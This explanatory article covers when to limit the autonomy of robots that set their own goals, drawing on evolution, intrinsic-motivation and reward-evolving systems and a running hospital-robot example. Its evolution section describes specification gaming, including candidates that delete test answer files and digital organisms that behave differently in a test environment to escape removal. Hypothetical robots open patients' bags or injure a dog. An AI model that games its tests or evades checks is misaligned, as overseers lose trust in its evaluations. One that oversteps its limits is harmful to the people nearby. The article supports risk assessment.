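# When and how to limit autonomy in robots that set their own goals

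## What it means for a robot to set its own goals

Most robots do jobs that people choose for them. A welding arm joins the same two parts all day, and a warehouse robot fetches whichever shelf an order requires. Researchers also build robots that choose for themselves what to practise, explore or achieve. The main methods are artificial evolution, which varies and selects robot designs over many generations, and learning methods that reward a robot for finding something new or getting better at something. Anyone running such a robot near people needs to know what it might choose, which choices to limit and whether those limits will work.

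Autonomy here means the range of decisions a robot makes without a person deciding at that moment, and it comes in degrees. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) distinguish autonomy from automation. Their example of automation is a driverless underground train, which may respond to many inputs but always follows fixed rules and never learns. A self-set goal is one that the robot generated or selected itself and that nobody specified in advance.

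An invented case makes the degrees easier to see. A hospital owns a delivery robot with wheels, a locked compartment and one arm. By day it carries medicines, samples and linen between wards. At night, when few people need deliveries, it practises new skills in the corridors and storerooms. Such a robot could make four kinds of choice:

1. How to reach an assigned goal. A nurse sends a blood sample to the laboratory, and the robot works out the route and the speed.
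2. Which sub-goals to use. To make the delivery, the robot decides that it must first clear a blocked doorway, and it practises moving trolleys until it can.
3. Which skills to acquire. On a quiet night, with no delivery waiting, it takes up opening drawers.
4. Which final goals to have. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards another. The robot would be choosing a final goal if it stopped treating deliveries and learning as the point of its work and took up, say, keeping the corridors empty.

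In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error to choose the means to an assigned goal. People write a reward function, which scores the robot's behaviour, and the robot learns to maximise that score. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Much of the trial and error takes place in simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, where dropping a sample does no damage.

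A robot that sets its own sub-goals has a different kind of freedom from one that doesn't. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish the two by what the designers fixed. Prescriptive rules determine what the robot will do, whereas general heuristics determine only the form of its behaviour and leave open which goals it will set itself along the way.

A robot that chooses which skills to acquire is engaged in open-ended learning, which means it keeps acquiring new skills and knowledge without being assigned specific tasks. Intrinsic motivation, a learning signal that the robot computes internally from novelty, surprise or improving skill, usually drives this process. People still give the robot the general task of learning as much as possible, which *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy* (Pianca and Santucci, 2022) phrases as "be curious". The hospital robot set itself the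 goal of opening drawers while pursuing the broader goal of learning that its builders had given it.

### Which of these choices working robots make

Most robots in use choose little beyond how to reach the goals they are given, and they finished learning before they were deployed. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of human-shaped robots that improve after deployment, notes that developers typically train a policy offline and then freeze it. Planning programs have also been breaking given goals into sub-goals for decades.

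Some laboratory robots choose what to learn. The nearest real counterpart to the hospital robot's night practice is an arm that Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Find Something You Can't Do*. Nobody tidies the table between attempts. A model that processes images and text identifies which tasks are possible with the objects where the last attempt left them, then picks one, favouring those the arm does badly. Each task is weighted by one minus its success rate over the last twenty attempts, with a small minimum so that no task drops out for good. If the arm has managed one task 15 times in 20 and another 5 times in 20, and both are possible, the model will pick the weaker one three times as often. Across eight tasks, success as judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times to put the scene right, about once every twelve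 minutes, so a hospital could not leave the arm alone overnight.

A more basic reservation is that people wrote the library of tasks, so the arm selects only from goals specified in advance. Pianca and Santucci treat choosing from a predefined set as a lesser degree of autonomy than discovering the possible goals, and that seems right.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does not use that library. Before anyone assigns it a task, the system has a language model propose practice tasks. It scores each proposal on how rarely it has tried that combination of object and skill, and on 4*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is a cautious estimate of how often the required skills succeed. The formula peaks when *r* is one half and falls to zero for skills that always work or never do. The system then writes a control program for the winning task, runs it,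 and keeps the parts that worked. On one set of simulated tests, the same downstream robot program succeeded 23.2% of the time with no practice, 24.7% after practising random tasks and 32.3% after practising tasks the system had picked.

All of that play happened in simulation. When the team moved the saved skills to a physical robot, successes on two simple tasks rose from 24 in 80 to 31 in 80, a difference that could be due to chance. Other designs choose goals in a similar way. *tinyDSM* (2026), a framework for very small robots, multiplies scores for novelty, progress and difficulty to decide which skill the robot should try to master next.

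No working robot chooses its final goals. Pianca and Santucci wrote that people had always supplied these goals, and called the idea of a robot choosing its own "entirely hypothetical". In 2026, van Lier and colleagues still set this ability aside, treating it as a mark of human or full autonomy.

### What counts as a new goal

Suppose that one morning the hospital's porters find four linen trolleys standing in a row across a storeroom door. Rolf and Crook's *What if* gives three senses in which the robot could have acquired a new goal. In the physical sense, a goal is a state of the world or an object towards which behaviour is directed, here the row of trolleys, and it can be new without the robot intending anything. In the teleological sense, a goal is new if an observer, here the porters, needs a new explanation for what the robot is doing. For the robot's engineers, that covers any behaviour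 they did not foresee or design. In the intentional sense, which concerns the robot's software, a goal is new if the robot has formed a new internal representation to guide its behaviour, or if something it already represented, such as the position of trolleys, has become a target.

The goal a robot appears to pursue can differ from the goals stored in its software, so a supervisor who checks only one can miss a problem. A robot with a wheel that pulls to the left could push trolleys against the door every night, and the porters would mistake the mechanical fault for a purpose. Inspecting only its stored goals would miss this behaviour, because the software would contain no representation of a blocked door. The robot could also hold a new internal goal for weeks while its movements looked like ordinary tidying, and watching it would not reveal the change.

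Rolf and Crook acknowledge that planning programs create new internal goals all the time, but argue that these sub-goals stay within the design because people set the top-level goal. Setting the top-level goal doesn't guarantee this. A robot told to deliver quickly might adopt the sub-goal of wedging a fire door open, which its designers would never have chosen.

Goals that go beyond the design altogether arise, on their account, in two ways. One is instruction. An owner tells a household robot to fetch cash from a machine at the bank, and the robot needs new goals for crossing roads, queuing and getting the money home. Having worked only in a house, where it may pick up anything its owner wants, it may have no concept of possession, and if the machine fails it might simply take cash from someone. The other way is initiative. A robot that learns to predict how much reward different situations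 will bring can extrapolate to situations it has never met and aim for one that looks valuable. It might bake a cake because cakes please its owner. It might also notice that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner, and silence the dog by injuring or killing it. (Rolf and Crook's proposed remedy is to let people's reactions shape what the robot values.)

The hospital robot could go wrong in either way. A nurse might send it to fetch a wheelchair from the car park, where it has no rules to follow. Or it might learn that full supply cupboards please the staff, and fill one ward's cupboard by taking supplies from another's.

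### Whether such goals are the robot's own

*Autonomy* (2007), a post on a robotics research blog, summarises Pim Haselager's 2005 argument that roboticists and philosophers mean different things by autonomy. Roboticists call a machine autonomous when it copes with unpredictable events without outside help. Philosophers usually also require it to act on goals it has chosen, whereas a robot's goals come from its programmers. Haselager asked instead what makes a goal belong to a system. He argued that a system can own a goal it never chose if the goal matters to its success or failure. For a robot, this happens when the goal arises from its body and control system continually working together to maintain homeostasis, that is, to keep conditions such as stored energy within the range the system needs. On this view, a robot that regulates its energy level is pursuing a goal of its own, even though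 it cannot decide to ignore its battery.

An advantage of the proposal is that it doesn't require free will, which mechanistically minded philosophers deny to people as well. But it classifies the hospital robot's goals oddly. Recharging counts as the robot's own goal, even though an engineer probably wrote the rule for it. Nobody asked the robot to open drawers, yet that goal doesn't count as its own, because the robot runs equally well whether or not it can open them. By the same test, a robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger might own that goal. Haselager could answer that ownership comes in degrees and increases as designers decide less, for instance by letting evolution shape body and controller together. Sims (2022) later pursued a related idea called "self-concern", a system's tendency to bring about states in which it can go on maintaining itself. These ideas don't help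 much in deciding what to limit, because a drawer that swings open into a patient does the same damage whether or not the goal was the robot's own.

The dispute about final goals matters more in practice. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who write on the long-term risks of AI have argued that a rational agent would never change its final goal. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument. The agent judges every action by its current final goal, including the action of changing that goal. Giving up the goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent rejects the change. Bostrom's well-known example is a machine built to make paper clips that ends up turning the universe into them.

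Totschnig attacks the argument's assumption that what an agent wants is independent of what it believes. Pointing out that people change their life's aims would not be enough, since defenders of the argument say that people are muddled and never had a truly final goal. He gives two reasons to reject the assumption. First, an agent understands what its goal means in terms of its picture of the world, which changes as it learns. If there were no paper left to clip, for example, it may be unclear whether anything still counted as a paper clip. Technical definitions do not avoid this problem, because they rest on theories that may turn out to be wrong. A modern chemist would have to guess at the meaning of a goal that mentioned phlogiston. Second, an agent with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal is valid only because of some value behind it, and would drop a goal that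 it found to have none.

The argument from meaning is the better of the two. The robot's behaviour can change even if its goal keeps the same name, as opponents of the argument can say it does. For example, if the hospital robot's goal is to complete deliveries, and it learns that staff count a delivery as complete once someone has signed for it, it may start to seek signatures. The argument from validity depends on a further assumption, that an agent will stop pursuing a goal if it sees no justification for it. Totschnig thinks the argument is incontrovertible, but a machine could understand how people justify goals and still go on maximising its score.

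The finality argument also offers less protection than it appears to, because it covers only changes that an agent would choose after weighing them against a single clear goal. Further training or a fault can alter what a robot pursues without the robot weighing the change.

Totschnig conceded in 2020 that the systems of the day had fixed goals and understood only a narrow domain, such as traffic for a self-driving car. His claim about domains is now out of date, since the language model that proposes tasks in Zhang and colleagues' system was trained on text about far more than robot arms. But he is still right about goals, because people wrote the scoring rule used to choose among the model's proposals.

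### Why builders want this autonomy, and what it does to risk assessment

Nobody can list in advance every task and place a useful robot will meet, and Rolf and Crook start their case for robots that create goals from this point. Nguyen and colleagues add that the list would not stay correct, because over years of service the surroundings change, the robot's body wears, its knowledge goes out of date and people expect more of it. In the hospital, new beds arrive with different brake pedals and the pharmacy changes its packaging. A robot with a frozen policy gets steadily worse at the job, while one that practises at night could keep up without an engineer's visit for each change.

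A risk assessment also starts from a list of what the machine will do, who will be nearby, and how much harm it could cause. An assessor who cleared the hospital robot on Monday had no reason to consider drawers, but by Thursday the robot can open them, and some contain scalpels. Van Lier and colleagues describe this as a problem of unknowns, not just uncertainties, because designers can imagine and simulate scenarios but cannot assign them probabilities. Laboratory experience is of limited help because most open-ended learning robots have trained in simplified settings with little to discover. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) warns that in a real building the same curiosity could lead a robot to reach into a personal bag or enter a forbidden room. A general-purpose robot is harder to assess because its builders do not know what kind of place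 it will work in.

Robots that set their own goals remain partly predictable. Van Lier and colleagues compare them with animals, which people live alongside without predicting each move. An animal's body, past learning and surroundings limit what it can do. Similarly, a robot arm that can lift only two kilograms cannot throw a bed. Fang and colleagues made their robot arm more predictable by fixing its task library, so that an assessor could review its eight tasks one at a time. This also means the arm will never learn to work a brake pedal unless somebody adds that task to the library.

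## How evolution and learning produce goals nobody wrote

The builders of a robot that sets its own goals still write a scoring rule. In artificial evolution, the rule scores whole robot designs, and a program copies the ones that score highest. In self-motivated learning, the rule scores a single robot's experiences, and the robot returns to those that score well. The builders have to run the system to find out which goals the rule leads to.

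### Evolution, step by step

Suppose a company wants a small walking robot and uses an evolutionary algorithm to design one in simulation. Each round, or generation, has five steps:

1. Genotype. Every candidate starts as a list of numbers, its genotype, which encodes the lengths of its parts, the positions of its joints and the settings of the network that drives its motors.
2. Construction. The program turns each list into a simulated body with a controller.
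3. Evaluation. The simulated robot runs for a fixed time, and a fitness function gives it a score.
4. Selection. The program keeps the genotypes with the highest scores and discards the rest.
5. Variation. The program copies the survivors with small random changes, often mixing the numbers of two parents, and the copies enter the next generation.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares selection by a fitness function to horse breeding, in which the breeder's preferences decide which animals have offspring. It also describes systems with no fitness function, where digital organisms compete for memory or processing time and those that copy themselves persist. Researchers mostly use those systems to study evolution, so an engineer who evolves a robot for a job will normally have written a fitness function. *Towards autonomous robot evolution*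 (Eiben, Hart and colleagues, 2021) calls evolving robots second-order software engineering, because the engineers build a system that builds the robot. The long-term plan it describes is to extend this approach to hardware, with robots that evolve in the real world.

People write the score used in step 3, but the goal forms in step 4. Selection preserves anything that raises the score, whether or not the builders intended it, and after many generations the surviving robots behave as if that were their goal. Their controllers need not represent the goal. For example, an evolved walker can head steadily across a floor without containing any number that stands for distance. This fits the teleological sense of a new goal, one of Rolf and Crook's three, in which an observer needs the goal to explain the behaviour but may find nothing in the software that corresponds to it.

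### How a fitness function goes wrong

Suppose the company scores each candidate on the horizontal distance that the centre of its body travels in ten seconds. An early walker shuffles at 0.05 metres per second and scores 0.5 m. Another candidate is a rigid pole two metres tall, with no working joints. Its centre starts 1 m above the ground and lands about 1 m to one side when the pole topples. The pole scores twice as much as the walker, so the program copies the pole.

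Later generations make this worse. The walker has to double its speed to match the pole, which may take many small improvements to its legs and timing, whereas a pole only has to get longer, and a 3 m pole gains 1.5 m. Longer trials help up to a point. The walker catches up with the 2 m pole in 20 seconds, but a 4 m pole stays ahead for 40.

Karl Sims (not the Sims who wrote about self-concern) ran into this problem in 1994. According to Lehman and colleagues, he evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

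Peter Krcah had to revise his score more than once when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the block that started nearest the ground rose, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing. Some creatures then appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole that fell head first and swung its foot into the air. The second score was a sensible correction, but both scores measured the height of part of the body, which a creature can raise without jumping.

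Candidates can also score well by disrupting the evaluation. One evolutionary program repaired faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test treated missing files, every candidate received a perfect score.

Charles Ofria's case is more worrying for anyone who plans to test a robot before releasing it. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from getting faster at copying themselves. Whenever one mutated, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped copying when those inputs appeared. Ofria then varied the inputs to match normal conditions, but organisms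 evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed each test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The organisms had evolved to pass the earlier tests without understanding that they were being tested, because the tests removed faster mutants that kept copying and left those that happened to stop.

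Evolution can also reach a high score by exploiting errors in simulated physics. Sims's simulator approximated movement in short time steps. Some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors built up and pushed them through the water. In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design a system for braking aircraft landing on a carrier. Evolution almost immediately found solutions with near-perfect scores, which applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero.

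Neither trick would work on a real machine, but the toppling pole would, because it obeys the laws of physics and satisfies the fitness function. Evaluating on hardware instead of in simulation therefore avoids the simulator's errors but doesn't correct a flawed score. If the makers of the hospital robot evolved its controller and scored it on how often its compartment went from full to empty, a robot that tipped blood samples onto the floor would score well both in simulation and on hardware.

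Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 that researchers sent in after an appeal. The collection shows that such results turn up in many kinds of software, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended and the actual score is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises people. There may also be cases that nobody noticed. Krcah, Feldt and Ofria all noticed something wrong because a number was far too good or rose when it should have stayed level, and they might have missed an exploit that added only 5%.

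### Evolving the reward functions themselves

In most of those cases a person wrote the score and the algorithm searched for designs that met it. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a system from Google DeepMind in which the scores evolve. Each member of its population is a pair: a reward function, written as a short computer program, and a policy trained to maximise that reward. Only the reward functions mutate. A generation runs as follows:

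1. The system trains a new policy from scratch on each new reward function. Policies that survived earlier generations stay as they are.
2. It runs every policy under every reward function in the population and enters the average scores in a grid, the cross-fitness matrix.
3. It applies a survival rule. A pair survives only if its policy gets the highest score of any policy on its own reward function and also beats a policy that acts at random.
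4. A language model called the planner reads the grid, along with figures for how well the policies do on their own rewards and how much they differ. It decides how many new reward functions to create. For each one it picks up to three parents, or none, and writes an instruction.
5. A second language-model role, the mutator, turns the instruction into code. If the code fails a test run, the mutator gets up to three more attempts.

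The survival rule can remove a goal that has nothing wrong with it. In this invented grid, three policies have trained on three reward functions:

| | Score for running fast | Score for staying low | Score for crawling forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to run fast | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy trained to stay low | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Policy trained to crawl forward | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Random policy | 0 | 2 | 1 |

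The runner and the crawler each lead on their own reward function, so both pairs survive. The crawler also scores 8 for staying low, which beats the specialist's 6, so the system drops the reward for staying low and the specialist trained on it. The same thing happened on a larger scale in an experiment where the system arranged playing cards. A policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* displaced four specialists, including one that sorted cards into ascending order. The range of goals shrank, then widened again as the planner and mutator produced new ones.

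Bolouri and colleagues tested the system on the card table and on three simulated bodies: a cart with a pole hinged to it, a one-legged hopper and a running body called Cheetah. They ran it three times in each environment, with different random seeds. They measured diversity as the average difference between the policies' rows in the grid, with each column rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so rows with the same pattern would score zero. Final diversity averaged 0.38 across the four environments for the full system, 0.22 when the mutator worked without the planner, and 0.16 when the mutator wrote each reward function without seeing any parents. The planner made less difference to how well policies did on their own rewards. The full system finished slightly ahead, 0.85 to 0.82, but the version without a planner had the higher average over all generations, 0.84 to 0.78.

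Some of the goals were odd. The usual cart task is to keep the pole upright, and a hanging pole counts as failure. But one evolved reward, *The Downward Stroller*, was for letting the pole hang straight down while the cart cruised along the track. On the Cheetah, the system evolved rewards for galloping backward, crawling with the torso close to the ground, and jumping on the spot.

It is less clear that nobody wrote these goals. Bolouri and colleagues say that the system received no target behaviour, but its prompts contained suggestions. The prompt's description of the Cheetah listed running backward as a possible objective, and the hopper's mentioned hopping as high as possible, which is most of what a reward called *The Pogo Stick* required. *The Downward Stroller* is better evidence of invention, because the suggestions for the cart were to balance the pole, swing it, or keep the cart's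 movement small.

The diversity figures should also be read with caution, because there were only three runs and results varied a lot between them. Each version of the system also generated its own reward functions, so 0.38 and 0.22 were measured with different functions. A fairer comparison used ten card tasks fixed before evolution began. The team took 15 finished policies from each version and trained a controller to switch between them. It then compared each controller with policies that had trained directly on the ten tasks for twice as long. Counting ties as half a win, the full system won 62% of these comparisons, against 53% without the planner and 47% without parents. The planner seems to help, but much less than the diversity ratios suggest, and this test covered only card tasks.

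Replacing the language model with a stronger one, Gemini 4 Argon, raised diversity on the card table to 0.80, 62% higher than with the model used for the main results. This matters for risk assessment because a software update could widen the range of goals a robot generates, even if its body and training method stay the same. The study ran entirely in simulation. For real-world use, Bolouri and colleagues call for human approval before deployment and reliable ways to halt the system and reverse its changes.

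### Signals that a learning robot computes for itself

Evolution replaces one set of robots with another. A self-motivated robot changes during its own working life, guided by intrinsic motivation. Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish three classes of signal:

- Novelty measures how much an observation differs from those in the robot's memory. The inside of a cupboard that the hospital robot has never seen open would score highly.
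- Surprise measures how wrong the robot's prediction was. The robot expects a drawer to slide and the drawer jams.
- Competence measures how much the robot has improved at reaching a particular goal. The signal is zero for a goal it always fails at, and zero again for one it has mastered.

These signals fade in different ways. A cupboard stops being novel once the robot has looked inside it a few times. Surprise fades only when the robot can learn to predict what happens, so a doorway where people come and go at random might hold its attention for months. Competence avoids that problem, because practice won't improve the robot's control over something random. But the robot can only measure improvement towards a goal it already has, so a system that relies on competence needs another way to find goals.

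A robot that sets its own goals also needs a policy that can pursue more than one goal. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current goal as an input, alongside what the robot senses, so engineers don't have to write a new program for each new goal. In front of the same closed drawer, the robot will pull the handle if its goal is an open drawer and drive past if its goal is to reach the laboratory. The goal can come from a nurse or from the robot's own software, and whichever supplies it directs the robot.

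Baldassarre and colleagues express the aim of open-ended learning as a formula. They imagine a robot that first explores its environment by itself and then receives tasks drawn at random from everything a user might ask for there. The best settings for its controller, *θ*, are those that maximise the expected value of *R*(*g*), the robot's total reward on task *g*, when *g* is drawn from the distribution of all possible goals in the environment. If the formula is applied literally to a hospital, that distribution includes opening a patient's bag. A robot that learned to do everything except open bags would score slightly lower than one that learned to do everything. Baldassarre and colleagues recognise this problem, and it is one reason they propose giving the robot a representation of its users' purposes.

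### How a goal enters the loop

A robot called GRAIL, short for Goal-Discovering Robotic Architecture for Intrinsically-Motivated Learning, shows where goals come from in this kind of system. Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2016), in *GRAIL*, tested it on a simulated humanoid that learned to reach for things. It works in a loop:

1. The robot moves about and notices a change in its surroundings, such as a light that comes on when its hand touches a button.
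2. It stores a representation of the change as a goal.
3. It selects one of its stored goals.
4. It assigns part of its controller to that goal and makes an attempt.
5. It checks whether the change has happened again.
6. If so, it generates a learning signal, which makes the movements that worked more likely next time.

The goal appears at step 2 as a record of something the robot probably caused by accident. If the hospital robot's arm brushes a handle and a drawer slides open, the open drawer goes into the store, and the robot can aim for it from then on. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) adds that the system builds a separate skill for each goal, and that a later version predicts from the starting conditions how often each skill will succeed.

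For step 3, GRAIL treats its goals like slot machines with unknown payouts, with improvement in place of money. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks* (2019) describes the calculation. The robot keeps a running average of recent improvement for each goal, and each new result moves the average 1% of the way towards that result. The last 69 attempts at a goal carry about half the weight in its average. The average therefore lags behind the robot's actual progress, and the robot may keep practising a skill for some time after it has stopped improving.

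### Choosing by learning progress

Researchers have long used learning progress to decide what a robot should practise. Suppose the hospital robot has three skills in its store. Over the past week, its success rate rose from 20% to 25% at carrying a tray and from 10% to 40% at opening a patient's bag. Its success rate at docking with its charger, which it has mastered, stayed at 98%. The gains of 5, 30 and 0 percentage points add up to 35. If the robot divides its practice time in proportion to progress, it spends 5/35 (about 14%) on carrying a tray, 30/35 (about 86%) on opening bags, and none on docking.

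The result depends heavily on the rule. Two of the systems described earlier choose by current success instead of recent improvement. The arm built by Fang and colleagues weights each task by one minus its success rate, and Zhang and colleagues' system uses 4*r*(1 − *r*) as part of its score. With the same three skills, and leaving out the other parts of each system's calculation, the shares would be:

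| Skill | Success last week and now | By learning progress | By one minus success | By 4*r*(1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a tray | 20%, 25% | 14% | 55% | 42% |
| Open a patient's bag | 10%, 40% | 86% | 44% | 54% |
| Dock with the charger | 98%, 98% | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Opening bags takes up at least 44% of the robot's practice under every rule. None of the rules includes whose bag it is or whether anyone minds, so changing the rule alters how much the robot practises opening bags but doesn't stop it. The robot is improving quickly at opening bags, perhaps because zips are easier than balancing a tray, so the learning-progress rule concentrates on bags.

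The shares are also less precise than they look. If the robot estimates each success rate from 20 attempts, a rise from 20% to 25% means five successes instead of four. With one more failure, the tray task would have shown no progress, and the robot would have spent the whole night practising with bags. Once the robot can open almost any bag, it stops improving and practises something else, but it keeps the skill. An engineer who looked only at what the robot was practising that week would see it carrying trays and could miss that it can also open bags.

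A robot that always chooses whatever promises the biggest immediate gain can end up worse off even by its own standard. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three skills. The first earns a reward of 1 on its own. The second and third earn a reward of 4, but only when the robot performs one after the other. All three start at 10% success, and each practice session adds ten percentage points. One session on the first skill raises its expected reward to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while one session on either of the others raises the pair's expected reward to only 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08. A robot that looks one session ahead will therefore practise the first skill every time and end up with a reward of 1. If it had 20 sessions, it could have mastered the other two skills with nine sessions each and earned 4.

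Their alternative plans how to use all the practice attempts in advance. Given 30 attempts, a real robot arm practised starting a toaster. Given 60, it practised opening and closing a microwave so that it could make oatmeal, which earned twice the reward. People had described the skills and set the rewards, so the arm did not invent these goals. But the experiment suggests that how long a robot practises overnight is a safety setting, because a hospital that doubles its robot's practice time may change which skills the robot learns as well as how reliable it is.

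Practice also has drawbacks that these rules ignore. *Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes a small robot arm that puts a cube in a tray and takes it out again. At the end of its first ten-minute session, the arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube without grasping it. Its rule offered no alternative, so the arm would have repeated the 48-second attempt indefinitely. The paper proposes subtracting penalties from the expected gain in skill for time, joint movement (which stands in for wear) and calls for human help. Telrandhe and Sharma have tried this on recorded data but not yet on the working arm. The penalty for calling for help would need particular care. If a hospital sets it high to spare the night staff, the robot will ask for help less often, including when it ought to ask. All three penalties reflect burdens on the operator, so the calculation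 leaves out other people, such as a patient whose bag the robot opens.

### A robot that found its own goals

GRAIL's successor, H-GRAIL, combines these parts. Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) tested it on a physical robot, a commercial UR5e arm, in *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots*. H-GRAIL makes decisions at four levels. The top level decides whether to look for new goals or improve at known ones. The second picks a goal, favouring those at which the robot has recently improved the most. The third works out which sub-goals have to come first, and the lowest uses a separate neural network for each goal to choose the arm's movements.

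The third level can make the robot pursue something that isn't interesting in itself. If a cylinder becomes available only after the robot presses a button, pressing the button gains value because it leads to the cylinder. In the same way, the hospital robot could start propping doors open because there is something to practise on the other side. In the 2019 version of this mechanism, a goal passed 30% of its value back to the step before it and 9% to the step before that. *Autonomous Open-Ended Learning of Tasks with Non-Stationary Interdependencies* (2022) extended the approach to dependencies that change while the robot is learning.

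When H-GRAIL looks for new goals, it keeps track of which starting situations have led to discoveries and arranges objects to recreate them. This is efficient on a laboratory table, but in a hospital storeroom the robot would move equipment around before having any particular goal for it.

The table in the experiment held three buttons that lit up when the robot's arm pressed them, a red cylinder in a round box, and an empty square box. The robot began with no goals but could discover six: pressing each of the three buttons, grabbing the cylinder, and putting it in a square or a round box. Each run lasted 1,500 rounds of up to eight attempts each. Halfway through, the experimenters removed the orange button, which made one goal impossible, and added a new round box.

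Over ten runs, H-GRAIL discovered and learned goals faster than two simpler versions, one that found goals only by chance and one that explored deliberately but could not choose where to start. It also adapted better to the change. Its advantage was clearest for the two box goals, which depend on other goals. H-GRAIL found these much earlier than the simpler versions did.

This is good evidence that a real robot can find goals that nobody gave it, but weaker evidence about goals that nobody thought of. The experimenters could list all six outcomes beforehand because they had chosen every object on the table and decided what the robot could sense: its distance from each object, which buttons were down, and whether the gripper was holding something. There is no such list for a storeroom, though the robot's body still limits what it can learn. As *tinyDSM* points out, a robot with lights but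 no motors can't learn to move.

### What a designer can inspect

How easily a designer can find an unwanted goal depends on where the method stores it.

| | Evolution with a fixed fitness function | Habitats | H-GRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people write | The fitness function | The prompts and the survival rule | The learning signals and the test for a change |
| Where a new goal first appears | In the behaviour of the survivors | In the code of a reward function | In the robot's store of goals |
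| What a designer can read | Genotypes, scores and lines of descent | Reward code, the planner's reasons and the grid | Stored images, success rates and current choices |

With a fixed fitness function, there may be no stored goal to read, so the designer has to watch the robot or analyze its controller. Analysis can work when the controller is small. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated agents were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food with poison, so the networks just switched between eating and not eating. A modern robot controller with millions of connections would be harder to interpret. However, evolution lets the designer stop between generations and examine every candidate before any of them has offspring.

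Habitats makes inspection easier by writing its goals as code. It is instructed to write simple reward functions with comments that explain the intended behaviour, and it saves every one. A reviewer could reject a reward before any policy trained on it. But the code doesn't reveal everything the policy will learn. Nothing in the name of *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* suggested that its policy would beat a specialist at sorting. That result appeared only in the grid, which covers only the rewards in the population.

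H-GRAIL keeps an explicit list of goals, which evolution with a fixed fitness function does not provide. But each entry is an image of a change, which can be ambiguous. When the arm grasps the cylinder, it blocks the camera's view, so the robot records the goal as the cylinder's disappearance. Knocking the cylinder off the table might produce much the same image. The list also grows while the robot works. An engineer who checked the hospital robot in the morning might find an image of an open bag, a success rate of 40% and a record of how much of the night the robot had spent on that goal. The engineer could not tell from the image whether the bag was lost property or belonged to a patient asleep in the next bed.

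## Deciding whether a robot needs a limit

An engineer who finds an image of an open bag in the hospital robot's store of goals has to decide what to do before the next night's practice. The engineer could delete the goal, keep the robot off the wards, ask someone to watch it, or do nothing. The first three are limits, meaning measures that take a choice away from the robot or make the choice depend on a person. Limits can also reduce how much the robot learns, since a robot that may touch nothing learns very little.

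### Six questions to answer

1. What can the robot choose here?
2. Who would bear the harm if it chose badly?
3. How severe would the harm be, and could anyone undo it?
4. Would small harms add up?
5. Could a person step in in time?
6. How much usefulness would a limit cost?

It helps to answer these questions for one place at a time, because a skill that is harmless in a storeroom can be dangerous beside a bed. The list of choices should cover routes, sub-goals, skills and final goals. It should also include skills the robot has stored but isn't practising, and whatever those skills give it access to, such as scalpels in a drawer.

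*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging how software agents handle risk, makes some distinctions that are useful for the next two questions. It separates the intensity of a harm from its scale and from the vulnerability of whoever suffers it. A rolling trolley may hit a porter and a patient with a new hip equally hard, but the patient is much more likely to need surgery. The framework also separates technical from practical reversibility. For example, a robot that has opened a patient's bag can zip it up again without restoring the patient's privacy.

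*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility first among its criteria for automating software work, because the only harm from an error that someone can undo is the expense. Approval cannot replace reversibility because, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. If a robot spills a blood sample, the sample is lost even if a manager agreed to the delivery.

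Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, quantify severity by assuming that a household robot will fail at some point and calculating what its body, the object it is carrying and anything inside that object would hit. For each of these parts and each person or thing nearby, they multiply the probability of a harmful contact, given a failure, by a severity score, then add up the results to get the impact. Suppose the hospital robot carries a flask of hot tea past a bed, and a burn scores 8. If a failing arm would spill tea on the patient 30% of the time at half a metre and 5% of the time at a metre and a half, the wider path cuts the impact from 2.4 to 0.4. The robot's planner weighs that reduction against the longer route.

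Multiplying probability by severity works well for comparing two paths, but it can't show that a risk is acceptable. A 50% chance of a harm that scores 2 and a 0.1% chance of a harm that scores 1,000 both come to 1. Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, so an assessor should look at the worst outcomes separately.

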